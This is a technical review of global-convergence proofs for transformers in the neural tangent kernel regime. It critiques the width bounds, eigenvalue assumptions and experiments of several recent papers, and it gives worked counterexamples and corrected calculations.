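An earlier theorem for deep, wide transformers does not need the kernel to stay near its initial value. *Global Convergence in Training Large-Scale Transformers* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that alternates attention and feed-forward layers, each with a residual connection. Each layer averages many heads or units and divides its update by the depth. The training loss includes weight decay, a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights, which keeps them from growing without limit during gradient flow.

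The first theorem shows that, at any fixed training time, the finite network approaches its infinite limit as depth and width grow, provided the width grows faster than the logarithm of the depth. The gap between them may widen exponentially with training time. The second theorem shows that, for any target $\epsilon$, the loss eventually falls below $\epsilon$ and stays there if the weight decay is small enough in proportion to $\epsilon$ and the network is large enough.

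The argument shows that, under two conditions, the flow cannot settle at a distribution of heads with a sizeable loss. If combinations of heads can approximate any continuous function, some change to such a distribution would lower the loss by more than it raises the weight decay penalty. If the distribution is also spread widely enough to include heads of the right kind, the gradient there cannot vanish, so the flow keeps moving. The argument does not limit how far the heads move, so the network can learn new features during training.

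Gao and colleagues need stronger assumptions to gain this freedom. They assume that the flow converges to some distribution, that the weights stay bounded, and that the limiting distribution has the required spread. They give informal reasons for these assumptions but defer verifying them. The theorem also gives no rate, so it doesn't bound how long training takes to reach a target loss. Barboni and colleagues derive convergence and an exponential rate, but only from an initialization that already nearly solves the problem.

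The approximation assumption is also hard to satisfy. It requires combinations of either the attention heads or the feed-forward units to approximate every continuous function of the whole sequence. Gao and colleagues rely mainly on the feed-forward part, citing the approximation power of two-layer networks, and leave the question open for attention. But a feed-forward layer processes each token separately with the same weights, so its units can approximate functions of a single token but cannot make the output for one token depend on another. Standard attention does mix tokens, but reordering its inputs only reorders its outputs, so it cannot approximate every function of the sequence either. The assumption might hold for attention if it were restricted to sequences with position vectors, but the theorem would then need a new proof.

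## Multi-layer language models: when the smallest eigenvalue is zero

None of the proofs so far covers a network that works like a language model. Barboni and colleagues leave causal attention open, and Wu and colleagues treat a single layer with one output per sequence. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (Chiwun Yang, 2025; not the Yang of *Tensor Programs*) analyzes a transformer with any number of layers and causal attention, as in GPT-style models. It derives exponential decay of the training loss, then uses this result to explain scaling laws, the regular way in which a language model's loss falls as its size, data and training time grow. The argument assumes that every layer's Gram matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue, and ordinary text violates this assumption.

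### One kernel per layer

Let $Z_b$ hold the $M$ token vectors of a sequence after layer $b$. Each of the $B$ layers computes

$$Z_b=Z_{b-1}+\frac{\omega}{\sqrt m}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(A_b Z_{b-1}W_b\big)S_b ,$$

and the network's output is $\varepsilon Z_B$. The matrix $A_b$ holds the attention weights, which the softmax produces from the scores $Z_{b-1}U_bZ_{b-1}^\top/\sqrt m$. The single matrix $U_b$ replaces separate queries and keys. $W_b$ has $m$ columns, one for each unit, and $S_b$ starts as random signs. The fixed numbers $\omega$ and $\varepsilon$ scale each layer's contribution and the final output. The network has no vocabulary. It returns a vector of $d$ numbers for every token, and training fits these vectors to noisy real-valued targets with the squared loss, averaged over $n$ sequences.

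Under gradient flow, each layer makes its own contribution to the fall in the loss. The contribution depends on a Gram matrix $H_b$ with one row for each of the $nM$ token positions. Its main part comes from $W_b$:

$$(H_b)_{pq}=\omega^2\; o_p\cdot o_q\times(\text{the share of units active on both } o_p \text{ and } o_q),$$

where $o_p$ is the attention-weighted average of the tokens at position $p$. Apart from $\omega^2$, this is the matrix that Du and colleagues studied, with attention averages as inputs.

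Yang assumes that at the start of training the main part of $H_b/\omega$ has a smallest eigenvalue of at least $\lambda>0$ in every layer. If the network is wide enough, the usual loop then gives

$$L(T)\le e^{-\alpha\varepsilon^2T}L(0),$$

where $\alpha$ depends on $\lambda$ and $\omega$.

The scaling claim combines this decay with a bound on performance on new data. Let $\xi$ be the noise level of the targets and set $\varepsilon=\xi/n$. Total compute $C$ is the number of parameters times the training time times the batch size. Until $C$ reaches about $n^6\log(nMd/\xi^2)/\xi^2$, the bound on the excess error falls exponentially in $C$, in a phase Yang calls "compute-starved". After that, in the "data-limited" phase, it falls only as $C^{-1/6}$. The exponent is 6 because the width condition makes the parameter count grow as $n^3$, the batch size is up to $n$, and $1/\varepsilon^2$ contributes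 $n^2$.

The abstract gives the exponent as 1/7 instead, perhaps because it accounts for a factor of $1/n$ that the proof of the decay theorem omits. The loss is an average over $n$ sequences, so its squared gradient contains this factor, and including it turns $n^6$ into $n^7$.

### What the output scale does to the width and the rate

The theorem requires a width of order

$$m\;\gtrsim\;\frac{n^3M^5e^{cd}}{\omega^6\lambda^6\delta^3B^2},$$

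where $c$ is a constant and $\delta$ the probability of failure. Yang points to the $B^2$ in the denominator as a sign that deeper networks can be narrower. But the theorem also prescribes $\omega$, which must be of order $1/(BM^2d^{2.5})$ up to logarithms. Substituting this value gives

$$m\;\gtrsim\;\frac{n^3M^{17}d^{15}B^4e^{cd}}{\lambda^6\delta^3}.$$

So doubling the depth multiplies the required width by 16, whereas under the original formula it would divide the width by 4. For 100 sequences of 10 tokens, with $d=8$, 12 layers, $\delta=0.1$ and every other constant set to 1, the required width is about $10^{47}$.

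The eigenvalue $\lambda$ includes another factor of $\omega$, because $H_b$ contains $\omega^2$ and the assumption divides by $\omega$ only once. If $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the unscaled matrix, then $\lambda=\omega\lambda_0$, and the required width grows as $B^{10}$. Some of this growth arises because the proof drops $\omega^2$ when it bounds the change in $H_b$. If the proof kept this factor throughout, the depth would cancel out of the required width. That would improve on $B^4$, but it still wouldn't show the claimed benefit of depth.

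The rate has a similar problem, because $\alpha$ takes a different form at each stage of the paper. The table gives the value of each form, up to constants, for the same 12-layer example, where $\omega\approx4.6\times10^{-6}$.

| Stage of the argument | $\alpha$ | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the key lemma | $\omega\lambda B$ | $5.5\times10^{-5}\,\lambda$ |
| Theorem in the main text | $\lambda/\omega$ | $2.2\times10^{5}\,\lambda$ |
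| Theorem in the appendix | $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |

The largest value is about four billion times the smallest, and the proof supports only the smallest. Yang also claims that the convergence rate improves with depth because each layer adds to the sum, but $\omega$ shrinks as $1/B$ and cancels this gain. If $\lambda_0$ stays fixed as depth grows, $\lambda$ also shrinks and the rate falls as $1/B$.

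The factor $e^{cd}$ comes from a bound on the attention scores that omits the scaling $1/\sqrt m$. With the scaling included, a score between two tokens of unit length has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt m$, or 0.01 for 10,000 units. This removes the exponential factor, but attention becomes plain averaging, as it does under the $1/m$ scaling at infinite width. The infinite-width kernel that Yang uses to bound the approximation error also replaces attention with the average of the tokens up to each position.

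### Hidden states that cannot move

The proof also contradicts its own conclusion. To keep the later layers' inputs stable, it bounds how far the hidden states $Z_b$ can move during training. Each of the $m$ units contributes a small change multiplied by its output signs. The proof treats these signs as random, so most of the changes cancel. The resulting bound on each hidden state's movement is a constant times $R$, the largest distance that any weight vector travels, and $R$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$.

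The output is $\varepsilon$ times the last hidden state, so it too can move by at most about $\varepsilon R$. That is far too little to reach targets of ordinary size, so the loss cannot fall to zero as the theorem claims. The mistake is assuming that the units' changes cancel. The signs are random at the start, but gradient descent moves each weight vector in a direction that depends on its own signs, so the changes add up. If a million units change by equal amounts, the total is about 1,000 times one unit's change when the signs are random and a million times when the changes are aligned. The two-layer proof of Du and colleagues relies on this alignment to fit the data with tiny weight movements.

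The small output scale makes a repair difficult. With 1,000 sequences and a noise level of 0.1, $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, so the last hidden state must reach a length of 10,000 to produce an output of length 1, but the proof keeps all hidden states at a length of order 1. Bombari and colleagues instead used very large output weights to reach the kernel regime.

### GPT-2 on TinyStories

Yang tests the scaling claims by fine-tuning four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The training sets contain 250,000 to 2 million stories. The runs use the AdamW optimiser and the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss shrinks as predictions approach their targets, so an exponential rate for the squared loss does not apply.

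As expected, the loss was lower for larger models, more data and longer training. Many theories predict this, including ones in which the network learns features. The experiments do not measure a Gram matrix or how far the weights move, so they cannot show whether the proposed mechanism is operating.

The experiments are also far outside the theorem's conditions. The bounds on data and training time require the parameter count to grow as $n^3$, which is about $8\times10^{18}$ for 2 million stories. For that data set, with a noise level of 1, the data-limited phase starts at a compute of about $10^{39}$. One pass through the stories with the largest model uses about $3\times10^{15}$ in the same units, even if each optimisation step counts as a full unit of time. All the runs should therefore be in the compute-starved phase, yet Yang identifies both phases in the plots.

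The data also cannot determine an exponent. For the 355-million-parameter model, the best validation losses at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 million stories were 1.59, 1.51, 1.46 and 1.44. A curve that approaches a floor of 1.39 as $1/n$ fits all four values to within about 0.02, and one that approaches a floor of 1.29 as $1/\sqrt n$ fits them to within 0.01.

The most specific test checks the theory's prediction that adding data stops helping if the noise level grows as fast as $\sqrt n$. Yang replaced tokens in the stories with either a special mask token or random tokens, raising the average share of replaced tokens from 10% to 20% as the data set grew fourfold.

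| Training data | 0.5M stories | 1M | 1.5M | 2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.59 | 1.51 | 1.46 | 1.44 |
| Mask tokens | 1.88 | 1.81 | 1.75 | 1.73 |
| Random tokens | 1.80 | 1.69 | 1.71 | 1.67 |

Yang concludes that the larger noisy data sets did not improve performance, citing a rise in loss from 1.69 to 1.71. But from the smallest to the largest data set, the loss fell by 0.15 with mask tokens and by 0.13 with random tokens, compared with 0.15 on clean data. More data helped about as much with noise as without it, so the predicted breakdown did not occur.

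### Sequences that begin alike

If the training set contains "The cat sat" and "The cat ran", a causal model's output after "The cat" is the same function of the parameters in both sequences, because it depends only on those two words. The Gram matrix therefore has two identical rows, as it does for duplicate inputs, and $\lambda_{\min}=0$ at any width. The same holds for each layer's matrix $H_b$, so Yang's assumption fails in every layer.

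Text sequences often share a beginning. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so among any 50,258 sequences at least two start with the same token, and many of the TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time". The assumption therefore excludes nearly every collection of text, although Yang's abstract describes the result as applying to arbitrary data distributions. The assumption can hold if each token is drawn independently from a continuous distribution, which is also the case in which Barboni and colleagues proved their kernel positive.

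A zero eigenvalue doesn't prevent the loss from reaching zero if the targets agree, for example if every story continues "Once" with "upon". But here "The cat" is followed by "sat" in one case and "ran" in another. With squared loss and targets $(1,0)$ for "sat" and $(0,1)$ for "ran", the best single output is $(0.5,0.5)$. The loss $\tfrac12\|e\|^2$ therefore cannot fall below 0.5, which rules out any proof that it decays to zero.

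Merging the repeated contexts repairs this part of the argument. Suppose context $i$ occurs $c_i$ times. With squared loss, fitting its $c_i$ targets is the same, up to a constant, as fitting their average with weight $c_i$. Let $\tilde K$ be the Gram matrix with only one copy of each distinct context. If its smallest eigenvalue is at least $\mu>0$, a short calculation gives the PL inequality

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla L\|^2\ge\mu\,(L-L^*),$$

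where $L^*$ is the loss that remains when every output equals its average target. The loss can then converge exponentially to $L^*$ instead of to zero.

Language-model training has the same kind of floor. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024) point out in *Next-token prediction capacity* that a context such as "I like" has a distribution of next tokens instead of a single correct one. The cross-entropy loss on each context cannot fall below the entropy of its distribution. For a context with two equally common next tokens, the floor is $\ln 2\approx0.69$ per prediction.

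Madden and colleagues' results also help show when the merged matrix is positive definite. They prove that a single attention head, or a weighted average of the tokens, can map different contexts to different nonzero numbers, even if each token's embedding is just one number. They then show that a feed-forward layer with at least as many units as there are contexts produces linearly independent activations for almost all weights. The gradients with respect to the output weights are then enough to make $\lambda_{\min}(\tilde K)$ positive.

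The eigenvalue can still be tiny, because long contexts often differ very little. Suppose the tokens are orthogonal unit vectors, combined by the plain averaging that Yang's scaling produces. The average at position 1,000 has a squared length of 0.001 and makes an angle of only about 1.8 degrees with the average at position 1,001. These two rows alone make $\lambda_0$ less than about $5\times10^{-6}$, by the two-input calculation for ReLU networks. Since the width condition contains $\lambda_0^{-6}$, this contributes a factor of more than $10^{31}$.

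### More outputs than parameters

Merging repeated contexts does not make the smallest eigenvalue positive when the model has fewer parameters than outputs, because the rank of $K$ cannot exceed the number of parameters. A language model outputs one number for each vocabulary word at each position in the training text.

Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K2, an open-weight model it released in July 2025, has about one trillion parameters and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, and that it was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That makes about $2.5\times10^{18}$ outputs, or 2.5 million per parameter, so at least 99.9999% of the eigenvalues of $K$ are zero. Even if the model had to fit only one number per token, such as the score of the token that actually came next, there would be 15 times as many numbers as parameters.

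Madden and colleagues use this kind of count to bound what a model can fit. A smooth model with $p$ parameters and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens can match arbitrary next-token distributions for at most $p/(V-1)$ distinct contexts. The divisor is $V-1$ because the $V$ probabilities must add up to 1. If the distributions come from a finite collection of text, the limit is about twice as high. A one-layer transformer reaches the limit up to a constant factor, and in their experiments training could reduce the loss of a model of about the minimum size to the entropy floor.

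For Kimi K2, the limit is about 6 million contexts, or one for every 2.5 million training tokens. For the largest GPT-2 in Yang's experiments, it is about 30,000 contexts, the number in 150 stories of 200 tokens each. The smallest training set in those experiments has 250,000 stories.

These counts concern the worst case. Real text is much easier to fit than arbitrary distributions. Most long contexts occur only once in a training set, so each has a single next token as its target, and a model can predict many of these tokens by learning regularities of language. But a convergence proof based on $\lambda_{\min}$ has to cover every possible set of targets.

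Giving up a fixed kernel does not by itself remove the limit. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proves convergence beyond the kernel regime for architectures that include multi-layer transformers with layer normalisation before each block. Its condition on the architecture holds if the last feed-forward layer has more than $Nd$ units, where $N$ is the number of training inputs. If $d$ is the length of a token vector, a standard transformer, whose feed-forward layers have $4d$ units, is wide enough for at most three inputs.

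### Convergence without a smallest eigenvalue

The eigenvalue condition can be avoided for networks with one layer. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) describes a layer by its distribution of heads, as Barboni and colleagues do. The output of a single layer is linear in this distribution, up to a constant, so the loss is convex and training converges globally. With more layers, each layer changes the inputs of the next, and the loss is no longer convex. The paper reports that the only known guarantee for deep models of this kind is local and requires a non-degenerate kernel.

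The kernel argument itself can also do without $\lambda_{\min}$ if one restricts the targets. Consider a network whose output starts at zero and whose Gram matrix stays constant, and let the loss be the mean of the squared errors. Gradient flow shrinks the squared error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by the factor $e^{-4\lambda t/n}$. Now suppose that the targets satisfy $y^\top K^{-1}y\le\nu^2$, which forces them to have small components wherever $K$ has small eigenvalues. (If $K$ is singular, the targets must have no component along the null directions.) Write the squared component along each eigenvector as $\lambda b^2$, so that the $b^2$ add up to at most $\nu^2$. The contribution of that direction to the loss is

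$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\,b^2e^{-4\lambda t/n}\le\frac{b^2}{4et},$$

because $se^{-4st}$ is never larger than $1/(4et)$ for any $s$. Adding up the directions gives $L(t)\le\nu^2/(4et)$, a bound that contains neither $\lambda_{\min}$ nor $n$. For example, a direction with $\lambda/n=10^{-6}$ needs more than a million units of time to reduce its share of the loss a hundredfold, but that share is at most $10^{-6}\nu^2$ to begin with.

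Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers*, prove a result of this type for an actual softmax at finite width. Their network has $m$ heads, each followed by a single unit with a smooth, bounded activation function such as tanh. Its output is a weighted sum of these units divided by $\sqrt m$. Each head has its own attention matrix with standard Gaussian entries, so as $m$ grows the attention weights stay random but the kernel has a fixed limit, as in the many-heads results of Hron and colleagues. The query is not trainable and can be, for example, the last token. The network returns one number per sequence.

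Half the heads start as copies of the other half with opposite output signs, so the initial output is zero. After each gradient step, the algorithm projects the weights back into a small region in which no head is farther than order $1/\sqrt m$ from its start. For a step size of $1/\sqrt\tau$, the average of the weights over $\tau$ steps has a training loss of at most order

$$\frac{D^2}{\sqrt\tau}+\sqrt{\frac{D\log(n/\delta)}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{D^3}{m}},\qquad D=d+\log(m/\delta'),$$

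with probability at least $1-\delta-\delta'$. The best single step satisfies a similar bound, and so does stochastic gradient descent with one example per step, on average over the random choice of examples.

The assumption on the target function replaces the assumption on $\lambda_{\min}$. The labels must come from a function $f^*$ for which there is a rule that assigns every possible random head a bounded displacement $v$, such that

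$$f^*(X)=\mathbb E\big[\phi(X)\cdot v\big].$$

Here $\phi(X)$ is the gradient of a single head's contribution with respect to its parameters, without the factor $1/\sqrt m$. If each head's parameters move by $v/\sqrt m$, up to the head's output sign, the linearised network outputs an average of $m$ random terms whose mean is $f^*(X)$. This average is within about $1/\sqrt m$ of its mean for one sequence, and requiring this for all $n$ sequences adds only a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$. The width therefore needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of examples, whereas Wu and colleagues require a power of $n$.

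The proof tracks the squared distance between the current weights and these displaced weights. The initial distance is bounded by the size of $v$, whatever the width. Each step of size $\eta$ reduces the squared distance by about $4\eta L$, apart from errors of order $\eta/\sqrt m$ and a term of order $\eta^2$ from the finite step. Because the squared distance cannot become negative, the average loss over $\tau$ steps is at most of order $1/(\eta\tau)+\eta+1/\sqrt m$. Setting $\eta=1/\sqrt\tau$ makes the first two terms equal. The resulting rate agrees with the estimate above, since $\tau$ steps of size $1/\sqrt\tau$ correspond to a time of $t=\sqrt\tau$.

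This argument does not guarantee exponential convergence. Reducing the guaranteed loss tenfold takes 100 times as many steps and 100 times as many heads, and for a fixed width the bound never reaches zero. If $f^*$ lies outside the class, the bound also includes the distance from $f^*$ to the nearest function in the class. When two sequences have the same content but different labels, this distance is always positive, because no function returns both labels.

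The constants are also large. With the explicit values in the proof, the settings of the paper's experiment ($d=8$, tanh and a bound of 3 on each part of $v$) and $\delta=\delta'=0.1$, guaranteeing a loss of 0.2 requires tens of trillions of both heads and steps. However, raising the number of examples from 5,000 to 5 billion would add only about 1% to the width.

The bound does not depend on the sequence length $M$, which appears as $M^{13}$ in the width condition of Wu and colleagues. The gradient with respect to an attention matrix depends on the sequence through the covariance of its tokens, weighted by the attention weights. If every token vector has norm at most 1, the trace of this covariance is at most 1 for any sequence length.

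The sequence length can still matter through the target function, however. By a short calculation, a random head gives any one of $M$ tokens an average weight of at most $e^2/M$, about $7.4/M$. For a fixed bound on $v$, every function in the class therefore depends less on any single token, other than the query, as the sequence grows. To represent a function whose value changes by 1 when one early token changes, as when a model has to recall a name from the start of a long document, the bound on $v$ must grow at least in proportion to $M$.

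To test the predicted rates, Arda and colleagues labeled 5,000 random sequences of 16 tokens with a "teacher" function constructed to belong to the class. They trained "student" networks with 8 to 256 heads for 4,000 steps and averaged ten runs. The lowest training loss, the error of the linear approximation and the error in representing the teacher all fell roughly as $1/\sqrt m$. These results support the predicted dependence on width, at widths far below those for which the bound is informative. They do not show whether the functions that language models need to learn belong to the class.

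In a second experiment, the network had to predict the next value of a series in which each value depends on the one $L$ steps earlier. The sequences contained $L+1$ values, and Arda and colleagues trained without the projection. As $L$ grew, the validation loss of a recurrent network rose, while that of the transformer with 64 heads stayed roughly constant. However, the transformer's memory use grows with $L$ because it must keep all $L+1$ values, while the recurrent network stores a state of fixed size.

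## Linearised attention: an estimate of the width the kernel regime needs

The convergence proofs prove that a network's Gram matrix behaves well at certain widths, but they do not show that a narrower network would leave the kernel regime. Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) make that stronger claim for a simplified attention layer in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*. They estimate that the kernel regime requires more than $10^{24}$ units for MNIST and $10^{29}$ for CIFAR-10, while the largest networks have about $10^{12}$ parameters. However, these estimates come from an upper bound on random error, which cannot show that a width is necessary.

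### Attention over a whole data set

Let $X$ be the $n\times d$ matrix whose rows are the training examples, each scaled to length 1. A transformer's attention layer mixes the tokens of one sequence. Minoza and colleagues instead let every training example attend to the entire training set, and they remove the softmax and the query, key and value matrices. What remains is

$$X\ \mapsto\ XX^\top X .$$

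Row $i$ of the result is $\sum_k (x_i\cdot x_k)\,x_k$, the sum of all training examples weighted by their similarity to example $i$. These rows are the inputs to the two-layer ReLU network of Du and colleagues, with $m$ hidden units. The attention step has no parameters.

The singular value decomposition $X=U\Sigma V^\top$ shows what the step does to the data. The inner factors cancel, so $XX^\top X=U\Sigma^3V^\top$. The original inputs have the Gram matrix $G=XX^\top=U\Sigma^2U^\top$, and the transformed inputs have

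$$U\Sigma^6U^\top=G^3 .$$

Attention cubes each eigenvalue of $G$, so it also cubes the condition number $\kappa = \lambda_1/\lambda_r$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $G$ and $\lambda_r$ is the smallest positive one.

For two examples with inner product 0.9, $G$ has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, so $\kappa=19$. Attention replaces the examples with $x_1+0.9x_2$ and $0.9x_1+x_2$. The new eigenvalues are 6.859 and 0.001, a ratio of 6,859. The angle between the two examples shrinks from 26 degrees to 1.4 degrees.

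### From matrix concentration to $10^{24}$

The Gram matrix $K_m$ of the finite network is an average of $m$ independent random matrices, one per unit. Unit $r$ contributes a copy of $G^3$ with zeros in the rows and columns of examples on which the unit is inactive. These zeros cannot increase the norm, so each contribution has norm at most $\lambda_1^3$.

The matrix Bernstein inequality, which Tropp (2010), in *User-friendly tail bounds for sums of random matrices*, proves in a sharp form, limits how far such an average strays from its mean. For a sum $S$ of independent symmetric $n\times n$ matrices with mean zero and norm at most $R$,

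$$P\big(\lambda_{\max}(S)\ge t\big)\le n\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{-t^2/2}{\sigma^2+Rt/3}\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the norm of the summed expected squares. Minoza and colleagues bound $\sigma^2$ by a constant times $n\lambda_1^6/m$. With high probability, then,

$$\|K_m-K_\infty\|\ \lesssim\ \lambda_1^3\sqrt{\frac{n\log n}{m}} .$$

They want this error to be at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\lambda_{\min}(K_\infty)$, which they bound from below by $\lambda_r^3/2$ using Schur's inequality. Solving for the width gives

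$$m\ \ge\ \frac{4\,\kappa^6\,n\log n}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Leaving out $4/\varepsilon^2$ reproduces the published magnitudes. For MNIST, $\kappa\approx10^3$ and $n=60{,}000$ give $10^{18}\times60{,}000\times11\approx7\times10^{23}$. For CIFAR-10, $\kappa\approx8.7\times10^3$ and $n=50{,}000$ give about $2\times10^{29}$. Another version of the paper omits $n\log n$ and gives $10^{18}$ for MNIST and $10^{24}$ for CIFAR-10, so $10^{24}$ can refer to either data set.

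### A sufficient width is not a necessary one

The Bernstein inequality bounds the error from above, so a small bound guarantees a small error, but a large bound does not show that the error is large. The theorem states that the width "must satisfy" the condition, but in their appendix on theoretical gaps, Minoza and colleagues describe the condition as sufficient. They add that only a matching lower bound, which they do not prove, could confirm that the impossibility is not an artefact of the proof.

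In the example with two inputs, the condition with $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ requires about a billion units. A direct calculation gives $\lambda_{\min}(K_\infty)\approx0.0137$, which is 27 times the Schur bound of 0.0005. This eigenvalue depends almost entirely on the 0.8% of units that are active on only one of the two inputs. A network of 5,000 units has about 38 of them, and its smallest eigenvalue is above half the limiting value in more than 99% of random draws. Bringing the whole matrix as close to its limit as Minoza and colleagues require takes about a million units, a thousandth of the number in their condition.

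The figure for MNIST also falls with the matrix Chernoff inequality, which Nguyen and colleagues used and which is in Tropp's paper too. With the same eigenvalue estimates, this inequality gives a width of order $\kappa^3\log n$, or about $10^{10}$ for MNIST if we ignore constants. Both inequalities apply only to the kernel at random initialisation and don't show whether it stays constant during training.

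The plain ReLU network would fail the same test. Without the attention step, the argument requires $\kappa^2n\log n$ units, or $7\times10^{11}$ for MNIST, yet Minoza and colleagues describe this network as converging in experiments with at most 4,096 units. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for plain two-layer networks, which requires $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ units even for small tanh networks. Elsewhere, Minoza and colleagues estimate that about 1,600 units bring one property of the linearised attention network within 5% of its infinite-width value. That estimate is hard to reconcile with $10^{24}$ because its constant also contains $\lambda_1^3$.

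Proved lower bounds are far smaller. All the two-layer proofs need at least $n/d$ units, which is 77 for MNIST and 17 for CIFAR-10. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) gives a similar bound for networks that learn addition modulo $p$, where the Gram matrix is singular whenever the width is below $n/(3p)$. For two-layer classifiers, *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (2022) gives a necessary width of order $1/\gamma$ and a sufficient width of order $(\log n)/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the margin by which the limiting kernel separates the classes. For random inputs on a sphere, *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes a proof that the smallest eigenvalue is bounded away from zero once $md$ exceeds $n$ by a factor that is a power of a logarithm. Real images are less favourable than random inputs, so MNIST may well need more than 77 units, but nobody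 has proved that it needs anything near $10^{24}$.

### More examples than dimensions

The argument does not establish a sufficient width for MNIST or CIFAR-10 either. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so at least 59,216 of the 60,000 eigenvalues of $G$ are zero, and Schur's inequality gives a lower bound of zero. Minoza and colleagues use the smallest positive eigenvalue instead, much as Wu and colleagues did in their flawed bound for the limiting kernel.

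This substitution fails for the three inputs in the plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Their Gram matrix has eigenvalues 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so $\kappa=1$, and attention multiplies each input by 1.5. The proof's lower bound on $\lambda_{\min}(K_\infty)$ is then $1.5^3/2\approx1.69$. But $\lambda_{\min}(K_\infty)$ can't exceed 1.125, the value of every diagonal entry of $K_\infty$, and is actually about 0.49.

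### How much of attention the model keeps

Row $i$ of $XX^\top X$ is $x_i^\top(X^\top X)$, so the attention step multiplies every example by the same $d\times d$ matrix, which is a fixed linear change of coordinates. It stretches the directions in which the data already vary most, the reverse of the "whitening" that practitioners sometimes apply to data before training. The rest is an ordinary two-layer network, so Du and colleagues' theorem covers it whenever no two transformed examples are parallel. A wide enough network of this kind therefore enters the kernel regime, but the required width is still in dispute.

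In a transformer, by contrast, the attention weights depend on the other tokens in the sequence, and training changes how they do so. Minoza and colleagues argue that their result extends to trainable attention, because any full-rank query, key and value matrices preserve the kernel's structure. Their appendix proves that the kernel still depends on the data and still consists of products of three similarities, but not that the condition number is still cubed. For instance, if $X$ has rank $d$, we can set $W_V=(X^\top X)^{-1}$ and the other two matrices to the identity. All three matrices then have full rank, and attention returns the original inputs.

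Random initial weights are very unlikely to produce that matrix, so the cubing may still apply at the start of training. Minoza and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover attention matrices trained along with the rest of the network. They also note that using several heads or layer normalisation could reduce the condition number. Trainable attention matrices would add their own terms to the Gram matrix, and these terms cannot lower its smallest eigenvalue.

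The experiments also rescale every row of $XX^\top X$ to length 1, which changes $G^3$. Minoza and colleagues argue that the condition number remains about $\kappa^3$ if different examples are nearly orthogonal, with inner products of at most $\mu/\sqrt d$ for a constant $\mu$. But they measure an average cosine of 0.318 between MNIST inputs, which requires $\mu\approx9$ even for an average pair. The correction they neglect is of order $\mu^2$.

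### Distance to the limit, measured in two ways

For the main experiment, Minoza and colleagues trained networks with 4 to 4,096 hidden units on all ten classes and measured the distance between each network's predictions and those of the infinite-width kernel. They reported these distances:

| Data | Network | Narrowest listed | Width 1,024 | Widest listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain ReLU | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
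| MNIST | With attention | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain ReLU | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | With attention | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

The attention network's distance from its limit grows with width, and Minoza and colleagues take this as evidence that it never reaches that limit. However, on CIFAR-10 the attention network is closer to its limit than the plain network at every listed width. On MNIST the plain network's distance falls by only 13%, so it hardly reaches its limit either. We also can't tell from a rise up to 4,096 units what happens in wider networks.

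Two choices in the set-up make large distances likely for both networks. First, the ten-class networks minimise cross-entropy loss, while the kernel predictor comes from ridge regression on the labels, which uses squared loss, so the two need not agree at any width. Second, the hidden weights start with a standard deviation of 0.01, and *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020) explains that the scale of the initial weights helps determine whether a network enters the kernel regime. Weights that start 100 times smaller need to move only a hundredth as far to switch a unit on or off. Since movement shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, the network must be 10,000 times wider to keep the share of switches the same.

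Minoza and colleagues also compared $K_m$ and $K_\infty$ using the same cosine distance as Wu and colleagues. By this measure, both the plain and the attention network approach their limits as the width grows. The paper reconciles the two results by arguing that the cosine ignores scale, so it would not detect the cubing of the eigenvalues. But $K_\infty$ comes from $G^3$ just as $K_m$ does, so cubing alone cannot make them differ. The cosine's weakness is instead that large eigenvalues dominate it. In the two-input example, replacing the smallest eigenvalue of $K_\infty$ with zero changes the cosine distance by less than $10^{-5}$.

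With softmax attention over the training set, the cosine distance was near zero at every width because the inputs to the ReLU network were almost identical. The scores are inner products of unit vectors divided by $\sqrt d$, which is 28 for MNIST, so no weight exceeds another by more than about 7%. Attention therefore maps every image to nearly the same average of the training set. The average cosine between transformed images was 1.000, and both kernels were nearly rank one. Minoza and colleagues rightly treat the near-zero distance as an artefact.

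This collapse also weakens the case for linearised attention as a stand-in for softmax attention. For small scores, the softmax output is the average of the training set plus a small correction, and $XX^\top X$ approximates only the correction. Minoza and colleagues drop the average because, they argue, it does not affect relative similarities. It does in their data, where the mean cosine between transformed images is 0.754 for linearised attention on MNIST and 0.066 on CIFAR-10. Neither version resembles a trained transformer, whose scores can be large enough to favour some tokens strongly.

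### Tracing predictions to training examples

Minoza and colleagues argue that methods such as TRAK, DataInf and EK-FAC, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction, assume a nearly constant kernel and so lose their guarantees for attention. To test this, they took the 10% of training examples that most helped a prediction, altered the images slightly with an adversarial attack, and counted how many became harmful according to the kernel formula. On MNIST, 28.9% became harmful for the attention network and 3.3% for the plain one. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 19.1% and 3.1%, but the gap disappeared when the task was only to tell cars from planes.

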